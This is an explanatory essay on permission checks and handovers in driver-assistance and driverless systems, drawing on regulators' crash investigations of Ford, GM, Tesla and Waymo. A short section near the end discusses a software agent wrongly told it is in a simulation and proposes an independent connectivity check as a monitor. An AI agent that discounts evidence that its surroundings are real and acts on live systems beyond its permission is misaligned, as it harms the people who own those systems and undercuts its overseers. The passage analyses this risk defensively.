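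BlueCruise has a more serious weakness when a driver using hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph. The car is then outside that mode's operating conditions, so BlueCruise automatically switches to hands-required mode. Ford has a reasonable case for this, since withdrawing all steering assistance at 80 mph could be dangerous and the new mode requires the driver to hold the wheel. But exceeding the stricter limit puts the car in a mode with looser limits, at a speed where mistakes are more dangerous.

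The switch also depends on the driver noticing it. The NTSB recovered data from a trip in San Antonio that ended in a fatal crash. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise showed two visual alerts to hold the wheel as it changed from hands-free to hands-required mode, and the driver applied torque within two seconds each time. The change can therefore work, but two responses by one driver are weak evidence of how often it does. In hands-required mode generally, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without torque, during which a car at 80 mph travels a third of a mile.

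A stricter design would treat 80 mph as the limit for both modes. Above that speed, the feature would return steering to the driver, and it would resume only on a new command after the car had slowed down. The NTSB called the 113 mph maximum "clearly excessive" and wants limits that reflect what the supporting safety systems can do, though it has not asked for this exact design.

### Super Cruise

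The usual procedure for Super Cruise is close to the strict design. According to GM's *Super Cruise 101* (2025), the driver turns on adaptive cruise control and waits for a white symbol. The symbol appears when the car is on an approved road, the driver is paying attention, and other conditions are met, including visible markings, working satellite positioning and no system faults. The driver then presses the Super Cruise button, and a light on the steering wheel turns green when the car takes over the steering. According to OnStar's *Super Cruise* page, the system also will not engage while Teen Driver, GM's mode for young drivers, is active.

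On some newer models, GM lets the driver give the command earlier. In a 2027 Chevrolet Silverado, the driver can press the Super Cruise button on an unapproved road. The car sets the cruise speed and will then "automatically engage hands-free driving when on a compatible road". On some 2026 models, the driver can enable Super Cruise while parked, and it may still be enabled from the previous trip. Once the driver engages adaptive cruise control, hands-free steering can start without a separate button press.

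These models still run the permission check, so starting this way does not necessarily mean starting in the wrong conditions. However, the driver's command no longer reflects a judgement about the road where the car begins to steer. Drivers save a button press and do not have to watch for the white symbol, but the car controls when it takes over the steering, and drivers have to notice the green light to know that it has.

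### Automatic resumption after an override

Both companies also let their systems restart after the driver has steered by hand. According to Ford's slides, if the driver's steering cancels BlueCruise, the feature returns to standby without a chime, then enters hands-on or hands-free mode once conditions are suitable again. When a driver steers during Super Cruise, the light on the steering wheel turns blue, and the system resumes after the driver centres the car in its lane.

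A feature that restarts automatically after the driver steers avoids the rule that every start needs both a check and a command. Suppose a driver steers around debris that the car has not detected. A few seconds later the lane markings are clear and the driver is looking ahead, so the feature restarts, using a button press made before the debris came into view. The driver's intervention was evidence of a problem with the road, but the restart does not take it into account. The permission check offers little protection, because it had also passed before the driver intervened. There may be more debris ahead, and Chevrolet warns that Super Cruise cannot steer around debris, cones or construction barriers.

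In GM's example, a driver moves over slightly to avoid a pothole. Pressing a button after every such correction would be tedious, so a designer can keep the feature active during small ones. BlueCruise already lets the driver steer within the lane without cancelling it. If the driver leaves the lane or takes over for more than a few seconds, the feature should return to standby until the driver presses the button again.

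Another compromise is to let a command expire. Some Ford models can move off by themselves after cruise control has stopped them behind another vehicle, but only on limited-access highways and only within about 30 seconds of stopping.

Ford gives two different descriptions of what pressing the brake does to BlueCruise. According to its slides for NHTSA, braking turns BlueCruise off, but according to its troubleshooting page, braking leaves it in standby. The difference may reflect different models or software, but drivers need to know which description applies to their car, because a feature in standby may be able to restart itself.

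### Leaving the operating conditions while active

A failed test should block a new start at once, because the driver is already in control. If the feature is already active, a failed test should begin a handover instead, because the system cannot always stop steering immediately when the driver's hands may be off the wheel.

When BlueCruise can no longer operate, it cancels if the driver is watching the road with hands on the wheel. If not, it displays a red message to resume control and sounds a warning. It also starts a series of warnings if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds. If the driver keeps ignoring them, the car brakes to 10 km/h when the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, or to a complete stop when the lines are not visible. A driver who lets the car reach the slowdown stage more than once can be locked out of BlueCruise.

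Super Cruise first flashes a green light when the driver seems inattentive. If the driver must take over, the light flashes red, the seat vibrates or the car beeps, and the car begins to coast. From this point the driver has to re-engage Super Cruise to use it again. If the driver still doesn't respond, a voice tells them to take control, and the car gradually stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and contacts an OnStar adviser. Super Cruise then remains unavailable until the driver has switched the car off and on again.

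The car also has to confirm that the driver has taken over, since a false confirmation would leave nobody steering. Super Cruise checks for hands on two of the sensing areas around the wheel. According to GM TechLink, steering force or pedal pressure can also count, but GM made these signals harder to trigger so that a pothole or an accidental knock does not register as the driver taking over.

How far ahead a handover must begin depends on speed and the time the driver needs:

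distance = speed × time

Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,100 metres in that time. If its camera recognised a line of cones 200 metres ahead, the driver would have just over six seconds before reaching them. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road should need much less than 35 seconds. At Level 3, where the driver may be doing something else, the car needs earlier warning from a map or server, or it must be able to slow down by itself.

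Conditions may also worsen gradually. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car that is following another at a safe distance when it starts to rain. The same gap may now be too short, so the car tries to drop back. It can continue if it could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and if it can restore a safe gap quickly enough. Otherwise it should carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

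A "safe stop" also carries risk, because a car standing in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes, the Ford struck a vehicle that was standing in a lane. Reaching the hard shoulder would usually be better, but the car must keep steering and detecting traffic for longer to get there. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) notes that the hardware a car needs after a fault depends on whether it must continue driving or only stop. Designers therefore have to choose the kind of stop before the backup equipment. Because a car may be unable to stop itself safely outside its operating conditions, as Brettin and colleagues pointed out, the handover should start before the car reaches the boundary.

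### Separating the check from the driving software

The simplest place to put the permission check is inside the driving software, which already has most of the information it needs. But an error in that software could then make the car drive badly and also report that conditions were suitable. Modern systems often use neural networks to interpret camera images, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that these networks can be very confident when they are wrong.

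Engineers have long used safety monitors to keep systems from starting in the wrong conditions. A monitor observes a system's inputs, outputs and internal state, and can block an unsafe result before it reaches the next part of the system. It works best when it has a separate source of information. For example, if a camera network misclassifies a farm track as a motorway, a monitor using satellite positioning and a map can still block activation.

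The monitor should also be simple, so that engineers can test it thoroughly. Hawkins and colleagues note that tests can check only a sample of points along a complex boundary. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model of the system always has a certain property, can cover every case in the model. But for a complicated system in a complicated environment, it is hard to show that the model matches reality.

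A small program that makes only the final decision whether to permit activation avoids much of the difficulty of testing. If its inputs are six yes-or-no checks and one command, they have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and the program should permit activation for exactly one. Engineers can test all 128, whereas they could never test every image a camera might produce. They can also keep the program unchanged when they update the driving software.

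A second computer does not necessarily provide this protection. Super Cruise has a second control module, but GM TechLink describes it as a backup. A backup helps a feature keep working after a fault, whereas a monitor is meant to stop the feature when it should not be working.

Full separation is also difficult because a car needs a camera to find lane markings, and Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. They therefore distinguish monitors for operating conditions from monitors that look for images unlike the training data and monitors that look for signs that the network is failing on a particular image. A network could misread the lane even when the car is on an approved motorway in permitted weather. The final yes-or-no decision can use results from all three kinds of monitor, but a simple program cannot correct a wrong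 result from any of them.

### The motorway trip, state by state

In a car with the strict design, pressing the button in the residential street moves the feature from off to standby. It stays there because the map test fails. The driver steers past the school crossing and onto the motorway. Once the car is centred in a marked lane and every other test passes, the feature becomes available. The driver presses the button again, and the feature becomes active.

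If the server has marked the roadworks as prohibited, the car can begin handing control back to the driver a mile before the first cone. Once the car confirms that the driver has taken the wheel, the feature returns to standby. If the driver had fallen asleep and did not respond, the car would stop safely before reaching the workers. If nobody has reported the roadworks, the car has to rely on its camera and may have only a few seconds to warn the driver.

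BlueCruise might not hand control back to the driver in a construction zone. Ford tells owners that the system may disengage there. The NTSB found that closed or narrowed lanes usually restrict hands-free mode, but roadworks alone do not. If a temporary lane were wide enough and clearly marked, the car could keep steering itself past people working a few feet away.

After the car passes the last cone, the strict feature becomes available again but restarts only if the driver presses the button. BlueCruise could restart without a press if the driver had taken over by steering. At the exit, the driver takes the wheel and the strict feature returns to standby. The map test keeps it there for the rest of the trip.

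## How well a system can tell whether conditions are suitable

A permission check can easily refuse to start a feature when a reading is missing or stale, but a recent reading that is wrong is harder to catch. Suppose there is fog on the motorway in the example trip. The car finds its lane with a forward camera and probably uses the same camera to judge whether visibility is good enough. The camera keeps delivering pictures in fog, and a picture of a lorry hidden in fog can look much like a picture of an empty road under a grey sky, so the check may not detect that visibility is too poor.

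Glare causes similar trouble, because the bright patch may hide a hazard. Dirt on the windscreen is easier to detect, because a smear stays in one place in the image while the road moves.

### What a car can and cannot verify

Some operating conditions are easy to verify. A car measures its speed from its wheels and can check the result against satellite positioning. Road type changes slowly, so a mapping company can survey a road months before any car relies on the data. Fog doesn't affect either check because neither uses the camera.

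Visibility is much harder to judge because it has no single value and depends on what the camera needs to see. A camera may pick out a lorry's lights at 200 metres but miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at 50. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, separates conditions that a car can counter, such as ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, from those it cannot, such as fog and airborne dust.

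Temporary closures are also hard to identify because the camera may detect every cone but the software may misinterpret them. A line of cones can close a lane, shift it sideways or just protect fresh paint. Some closures begin without cones, with only a sign on the slip road or a patrol car slowing the traffic.

A system may also meet dangers that nobody has listed. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that a written operational design domain (ODD) is necessarily an approximation. Engineers can often give a sensible range for one quantity at a time, but how quantities affect each other can be almost impossible to define in advance, for example when weather is involved. A driving feature might be designed for speeds up to 80 mph, for wet roads and for a low sun, each of which may be harmless alone.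 But when the car is travelling at 75 mph on a wet road towards a low sun, reflections may hide the lane markings, and a check that tests the three conditions separately will pass them all.

Specifying the operating conditions more carefully can't fully close this gap. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers usually turn to machine learning where nobody can specify those conditions well, because a network can learn from examples instead.

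Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the boundary from recorded data. Each recorded situation that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point, such as one combination of speed, rain and sun angle. A new situation x gets a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for its closeness to anchor i. The method then combines the scores from all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

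A situation that scores 0.6 against one anchor, 0.5 against another and zero against the rest gets a total of 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. It counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if this total reaches a threshold. If a situation known to be unsuitable reaches the threshold, the method shrinks the reach of nearby anchors until the total falls below it.

Engineers set the threshold using valid situations that they kept out of the construction and a documented rate at which they accept wrongly excluding such situations. A rate of 3% means accepting about three wrong refusals in every 100 valid requests, provided that future requests resemble the recorded ones. It does not limit wrong starts in unrecorded conditions. The method also uses only the quantities that someone chose to measure, so it cannot account for the danger of a low sun on wet roads if the recordings omit the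 sun's angle. Christensen and colleagues tested it on artificial data and an aviation case, so its value for cars is still unproven.

### Unfamiliar pictures and familiar-looking ones

Nobody can list every acceptable picture from a camera, so monitors of learned components compare each new picture with the training data. Dario and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Some monitors check the picture for unusual statistical patterns before the main network processes it. Others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of pictures well, so a poor copy suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. A monitor can also measure how far the main network's internal activity is from the activity recorded in training. The simplest approach rejects the network's low-confidence answers, but it misses wrong answers given with high confidence.

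An image can be unfamiliar to a system because of how it looks or what it shows. Fog, unusual lighting or a different camera can change how an image looks, which engineers call covariate shift. They use the term semantic shift when the content is unfamiliar, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights.

Both kinds of unfamiliarity are imperfect signs of danger. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for the network's errors. A network may handle a strange pink sunrise well but fail on a picture that closely resembles its training data.

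Training rarely removes every error. If a network is right about 99.9% of ordinary motorway pictures, the one in a thousand it gets wrong may look just as ordinary. The important part of a picture can also be tiny. A stationary lorry in the distance may fill a few hundred pixels out of several million, so a monitor that compares whole pictures classifies the scene as a normal motorway. The crash at Mountain View happened on a divided motorway with some faded paint, which may not have looked unusual.

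Adding training data can make this kind of monitor less useful. If engineers train both the network and its monitor on thousands of foggy pictures, fog becomes familiar and the monitor stops flagging it. The network may then drive better in light fog, but it still can't detect a lorry hidden by fog.

Dario and colleagues also note that most of these monitors were designed to label whole images, and that few exist for the harder task of finding objects within an image, which a car must do. Somebody also has to establish the conditions in which a learned monitor itself works. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method partly because such a detector would need its own ODD.

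### How sure the car has to be

Since the tests are imperfect, the car can only estimate the probability p that its operating conditions are met. The designer decides how high p must be. Let B be the benefit of a right start and H the harm of a wrong one, both compared with leaving the driver to drive by hand. A start is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, which is positive when

p > H / (H + B)

If starting in unsuitable conditions does as much harm as starting in suitable ones does good, the car should start whenever the probability that conditions are suitable is above 50%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, that probability must exceed 99%.

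For a hands-free motorway feature, the benefit B might be a less tiring journey and perhaps a slightly lower risk of a crash. The harm H is an average over all wrong starts, most of which end without incident and a few of which kill someone. Designers can only estimate B and H roughly, but they choose a ratio between them whenever they set a threshold, even if they never write it down.

In a hypothetical case, drivers ask to start a feature 10,000 times, and 500 of those requests come outside its operating conditions. If the system's check misses 2% of those 500 and refuses 3% of the 9,500 valid requests, the result is 10 wrong starts and 285 wrong refusals.

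Before the check runs, a typical request has a 95% chance of being valid. Of the 9,225 requests that pass, 9,215 are valid, so passing raises the chance to 99.89%. That is more than enough if a wrong start does 99 times as much harm as a right start does good. If it does 1,000 times as much, the chance must be at least 99.90%, and the check falls just short. The harm from the 10 wrong starts would then outweigh the benefit of the 9,215 right ones.

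The designer can tighten the check by demanding a higher p before it permits a start. The figures for the two tighter settings below are also invented:

| Setting | Unsuitable requests missed | Wrong starts | Valid requests refused | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 10 | 3% | 285 |
| Tighter | 1% | 5 | 8% | 760 |
| Tightest | 0.4% | 2 | 20% | 1,900 |

Moving from the original setting to the tighter one prevents five wrong starts and adds 475 wrong refusals, or 95 for each wrong start prevented. That is worth doing if H is more than 95 times B. The next step costs 380 refusals for each wrong start prevented, so it needs a much larger H to justify it. (These sums leave out how drivers react to a feature that keeps refusing them, which can change the costs considerably.)

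The 2% miss rate may also hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose 480 of the 500 unsuitable requests come from ordinary roads, and the map catches them all. The other 20 come in fog, and the camera misses 10. The overall miss rate is still 2%, but the check misses half of the unsuitable requests in fog. If all 500 came in fog, the same check would allow 250 wrong starts. A manufacturer that reports only an average across all conditions therefore tells buyers very little about how the check performs in fog.

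The rule also needs p to be well calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the requests the car rates as 99% likely to be valid are valid. If the camera can't tell fog from an overcast sky, p stays high in fog. With a higher threshold, the car may then refuse many valid requests and still start in fog.

More information helps a system judge whether conditions are suitable in cases where a stricter threshold does not. Radar gives a coarser picture than a camera, but fog and glare hardly affect it. A car could also predict glare without its camera, by using the time, its position and its heading to calculate when a low sun will be straight ahead. If the map shows a large sign 200 metres ahead but the camera does not detect it until the car is 60 metres away, visibility is probably poor.

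### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which removed a source of information independent of the cameras. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system, relies on this detection system.

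NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a Model Y using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

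NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency believes it may not know of every crash, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search. It is also examining six more recent incidents.

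Tesla started developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA also noted Tesla's April 2025 statement that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates degradation from glare.

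The figure of three in nine suggests that the update would not have changed most of the known failures. It doesn't measure how good the updated detector is, because investigators were looking for crashes in poor visibility, so the nine cases exclude every time the detector gave a timely warning and no crash followed.

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information assumed in the invented example. Tesla must supply counts of the detector's true and false positives and negatives, its thresholds, and any conditions it cannot recognise. NHTSA also asked what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes caused the system to miss more real cases. With those figures, investigators could see which errors Tesla chose to reduce and how that affected other errors.

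In its letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, which could let a designer issue warnings earlier and more often, but it also makes a real warning easier to miss.

It is unclear whether Tesla considers fog to be outside FSD's operating conditions. NHTSA asks the company to explain public statements including Elon Musk's that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Taken literally, these statements mean that poor visibility would never be a reason to keep FSD from starting.

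The investigation is about warnings while FSD is active, but a visibility check before FSD starts would need the same kind of detector. That check could use a stricter threshold while the driver is still steering. Even a strict threshold would fail in the crashes where the detector registered no problem.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December the investigation had apparently led to neither a recall nor a closure.

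### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo runs taxis without drivers, so nobody is at the wheel to correct the software if it misreads a closure. The events in the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the company's later filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | Who restricted them |
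|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed motorway lanes | Waymo, on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo, on 10 and 11 November, and California, on 11 November |

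These events are evidence about how well a system can recognise a temporary closure, which a permission check would also have to do. They are not wrong starts, because the cars were already driving themselves.

In its recall report, Waymo gave two possible causes for the spring events: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. A better camera would help only with the first, which is an error in p under the threshold rule. The second is an error in weighing the harm.

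Waymo changed the software to address both causes and also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible use of an uncertain detector because slowing down does little harm compared with hitting a worker. The car can therefore slow down on much weaker evidence than it would need before abandoning its route.

Waymo began returning to motorways on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Eleven more cars entered closed lanes that autumn, so the repair was incomplete. Determining whether the miss rate had fallen would require a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly.

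People, not the cars themselves, withdrew the fleet's permission to use motorways. Waymo's safety staff restricted the fleet first. Then, on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every motorway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited incidents in which three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem.

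Waymo then suspended driverless motorway trips elsewhere in the United States. It filed a recall for the closed-lane problem on 19 November and was still working on a permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

The motorway ban replaces a condition the cars could not verify reliably, "no closed lanes", with one they can verify easily, "no motorways". It keeps the cars off motorways with closed lanes, but it also rules out every trip that would have used an open motorway. Waymo had tried something similar with flooded roads. According to NHTSA, an interim remedy in April 2026 tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps. In May, however, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded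 streets, so a simpler condition also has to be strict enough to keep cars out of unsuitable conditions.

Better information from outside the car would allow narrower limits. The Phoenix roadworks were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials send driverless fleets a temporary zone that their cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. This should help with a fire or a long closure, but it would probably come too late when a patrol car has just begun to slow the traffic.

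### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers, also has operating conditions. For example, a security test may be acceptable only if the agent can reach nothing outside the test. If the agent's instructions describe its surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet, the agent may find evidence that its surroundings are real and could discount that evidence because of its instructions.

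The threshold rule shows why discounting such evidence would be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has good reason to be 99% sure it is in a simulation, and then notices something ten times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:10, and p falls to about 91%. The agent may still reasonably believe it is in a simulation. But if acting on a real system would do 99 times as much harm as finishing the test does good, p must exceed 99% for the agent to proceed, so it should stop and ask.

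When a user tells an agent that its surroundings are simulated, that is a declaration, like a driver's tap on "I understand", and in this example it is false. Requiring a human command before each test would probably not help, because a person who believes the test is isolated will give the command. It is much easier to check whether the test computer can reach the internet than whether a scene "looks real". A separate program can try the connection before the agent starts, and block the start if the connection works.

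## Reasons to require a human command

A human command may not have helped with the software agent, and the same doubt applies to cars. If a permission check already blocks a hands-free feature on unsuitable roads, requiring the driver to press a button is useful only if it adds something the check lacks.

There are five arguments for requiring a human command before an automated driving system starts. The driver knows things the sensors do not detect, two judgements catch more errors than one, a deliberate act makes the driver aware that the roles have changed, responsibility is clearer when somebody chose to start the system, and people accept the car's control more readily when they can grant or withhold it. Some of these arguments work only if the driver gives the command at the moment the car takes over.

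### What only the driver knows

The driver may know of a reason not to start the system that its checks would miss. Suppose that on the motorway trip the map, the lane markings and the weather all pass, but a child in the back seat says she is about to be sick, and the driver expects to pull over within a minute. The driver may also have heard the trailer come off its coupling, or had a call from a friend about water across the road two miles ahead. Either may put the car outside its operating conditions without the car detecting it. Even a perfect check of those conditions would miss the sick child, because she has nothing to do with them.

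However, the driver could use this knowledge without having to start the feature. The car could announce that it was about to start the feature, and the driver could cancel. Manufacturers can also close some of the gaps in what the car detects, for example with a sensor on the trailer coupling.

If the driver does nothing, a system that requires a command stays off and the driver keeps driving, whereas a system that only allows a veto starts. A driver who is busy with a sick child may well do nothing, so a veto is least reliable when the driver's knowledge matters most. This supports requiring a command at the start, but the driver also needs an off switch in case they hear about a flood ten minutes later.

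### The value of a second judgement

Suppose the permission check wrongly permits 20 starts. If drivers judge the road for themselves and decline 70% of them, 6 remain:

20 × (1 − 0.7) = 6

If drivers treat the "available" light as advice and decline only 10%, 18 remain. The car and the button are the same in both cases, so the benefit comes from the driver's independent judgment.

The percentage has to be measured on the starts that the check wrongly allowed. A driver who recognises 70% of all unsuitable roads may do much worse on these starts, because the check has already removed easy cases such as residential streets. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrongly allowed starts involve cones in plain view and 10 involve black ice. If drivers decline nine of the first group and one of the second, 10 wrong starts remain, even if the drivers are careful.

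Drivers also have to decline selectively. The table adds 9,000 starts that the check rightly permits, with invented rates of declining them:

| What drivers do | Wrong starts remaining, out of 20 | Right starts declined, out of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the road for themselves | 6 | 180 |
| Follow the light | 18 | 45 |
| Forget to press the button 70% of the time | 6 | 6,300 |

Forgetful drivers prevent as many wrong starts as careful ones, but only because they rarely use the feature. The careful drivers give up about 13 right starts for each wrong start they prevent. This is worthwhile if a wrong start does more than 13 times as much harm as a right start does good. The loss is smaller if some of them preferred to drive.

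One road study gives reason to doubt that drivers' requests always reflect a judgement about the road. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, put 16 drivers in a modified Volvo in Gothenburg, Sweden. It offered a Level 2 feature and what appeared to be a Level 3 system, which was really a person driving from a concealed position in the back seat. The researchers explained that Level 3 worked only in certain conditions and that the car would prompt the driver when it was available. Drivers still tried to start it outside those conditions 19 times. (The paper's text attributes the attempts to four drivers, while its table appears to list 15.)

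The researchers attribute this to trial and error. A driver who presses a button to find out whether the system will start is relying on the car to judge whether the road is suitable. Requiring a command without a check would have protected these drivers poorly. The study does not show how often drivers decline when the car wrongly offers to start the system, and the calculation depends on that figure.

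A light that comes on before the driver decides makes the driver more likely to follow it. Hiding the result until the driver presses the button would keep the driver's judgement separate from the car's, but it would encourage more trial and error. The car could instead display what it has not checked, such as ice, so that the driver knows what to look for.

### Knowing who is driving

The third argument is that drivers are more likely to notice a change of roles if they cause it themselves. The evidence comes mainly from studies of mode confusion and supports the argument less than one might expect.

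In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot for about 40 minutes on public roads in England, with a safety driver beside them. Four of the 12 were confused about the mode, five times in total, and each time they believed Autopilot was on when it was off.

One driver moved the control stalk to start Autopilot and let go of the wheel, although the display showed that the car was still in manual mode. The driver quickly noticed and took hold again. Another driver kept both hands near the wheel to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself, but a slight turn of the wheel had already switched Autopilot off. When the car failed to leave the road, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", without realizing that Autopilot had not been steering.

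In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers using a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many accidentally switched the automation off while using the car's controls, and some then thought it was still driving. Kim and colleagues report that these drivers often noticed a change of mode from the car's speed rather than the display, and that they missed an accidental switch-off even though the car had also made a sound.

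In Gothenburg, some drivers confused the two levels of automation. Five of the 16 took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required hands on, and three kept their hands on in Level 3, which did not. Three were unsure which mode the car was in after the first takeover request. Two of them had expected it to return to Level 2, but it had returned to manual driving.

*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reports 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers. It analyses the same 16 people and drives as the first study, so its count does not independently confirm that study.

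A driver who lets go of the wheel in Level 2 may think the car is in Level 3, may be testing it, or may know the rule and ignore it, so letting go is uncertain evidence of what the driver believes. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, call for more discussion of how well researchers measure mode awareness, because researchers often infer drivers' understanding from behaviour. The Tesla cases are better evidence of drivers' beliefs, because the researchers counted a case when a driver said the car was in one mode and it was in another.

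Drivers were confused even though all of these cars waited for a command. In the stalk case, the command contributed to the mistake, because the driver apparently took moving the stalk as proof that Autopilot had started. A required command mainly guards against the opposite error, in which the car is steering and the driver does not know it. These studies contain few clear cases of that error, perhaps because drivers had to start each feature themselves. Testing that explanation would require experiments that compare features started by the driver with features started by the car.

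*Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for requiring a command. It reports a survey of 1,487 Americans whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. 17.1% believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% believed it had no lane keeping. If lane keeping started by itself, many of the owners who didn't know they had it might feel the wheel move without knowing why. Requiring a command prevents that surprise, but these owners may then never use a feature they have paid for.

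### Responsibility for the start

The fourth argument is that requiring a command makes a person responsible for the choice to start the system. A driver quoted in the Gothenburg study by Novakazi and colleagues said that being able to activate and deactivate the system "makes me responsible for what to choose". If the system starts itself, nobody in the car has made that choice. A record of the driver pressing a button can show who decided and when.

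A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why a record of the start is not enough. A Tesla left a residential street and hit a house, killing someone inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press (2026). The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving. But data from the car indicated that the driver then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. A record of the start alone would have supported the driver's account without showing the override.

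Ford faced a similar dispute over a pickup that overturned near Toledo, Ohio. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that the passenger, a Ford engineer, told the company that BlueCruise would not turn off. Ford replied that the truck's data showed the driver had switched off cruise control and then fully pressed the accelerator, and that neither system was active in the last 20 seconds. Assigning responsibility clearly therefore requires a record of every change of control, including those the driver did not intend.

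The button could also shift blame onto drivers. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large cite a warning that drivers could end up with "none of the control but all of the accountability" for a system designed without regard to how people perform. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated suggest that pressing the button does not make a person able to supervise for the next hour.

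The argument survives if the command makes the driver answerable only for the decision to start. A driver who presses the button on a clear road, with every test passed, has made a reasonable choice even if the car later steers into a barrier. A driver who presses it while looking at a line of cones has not. The manufacturer remains answerable for a check that permitted the start and for how the car drives afterwards. (How courts divide legal liability is a separate matter, and the Miami jury in the Benavides case gave a share to both sides.)

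### Control that people can withhold

The last argument is about acceptance. Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Handing Over the Keys*, had 12 people drive a simulator twice, once as a normal car and once as a car that monitored them and took evasive action when it detected danger. From interviews afterwards, the researchers identified loss of agency and loss of confidence as problems for designers. They also cite Van der Laan and colleagues, who found that people are less likely to accept systems that restrict a driver's control.

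That simulated car took over in a moment of danger, whereas a motorway feature might start on a quiet stretch of road. People may also get used to giving up control. Linehan and colleagues describe a study by Large and colleagues in which participants spent 30 minutes a day for five days on a simulated automated commute. They were generally willing to let the car take control and soon became absorbed in other tasks.

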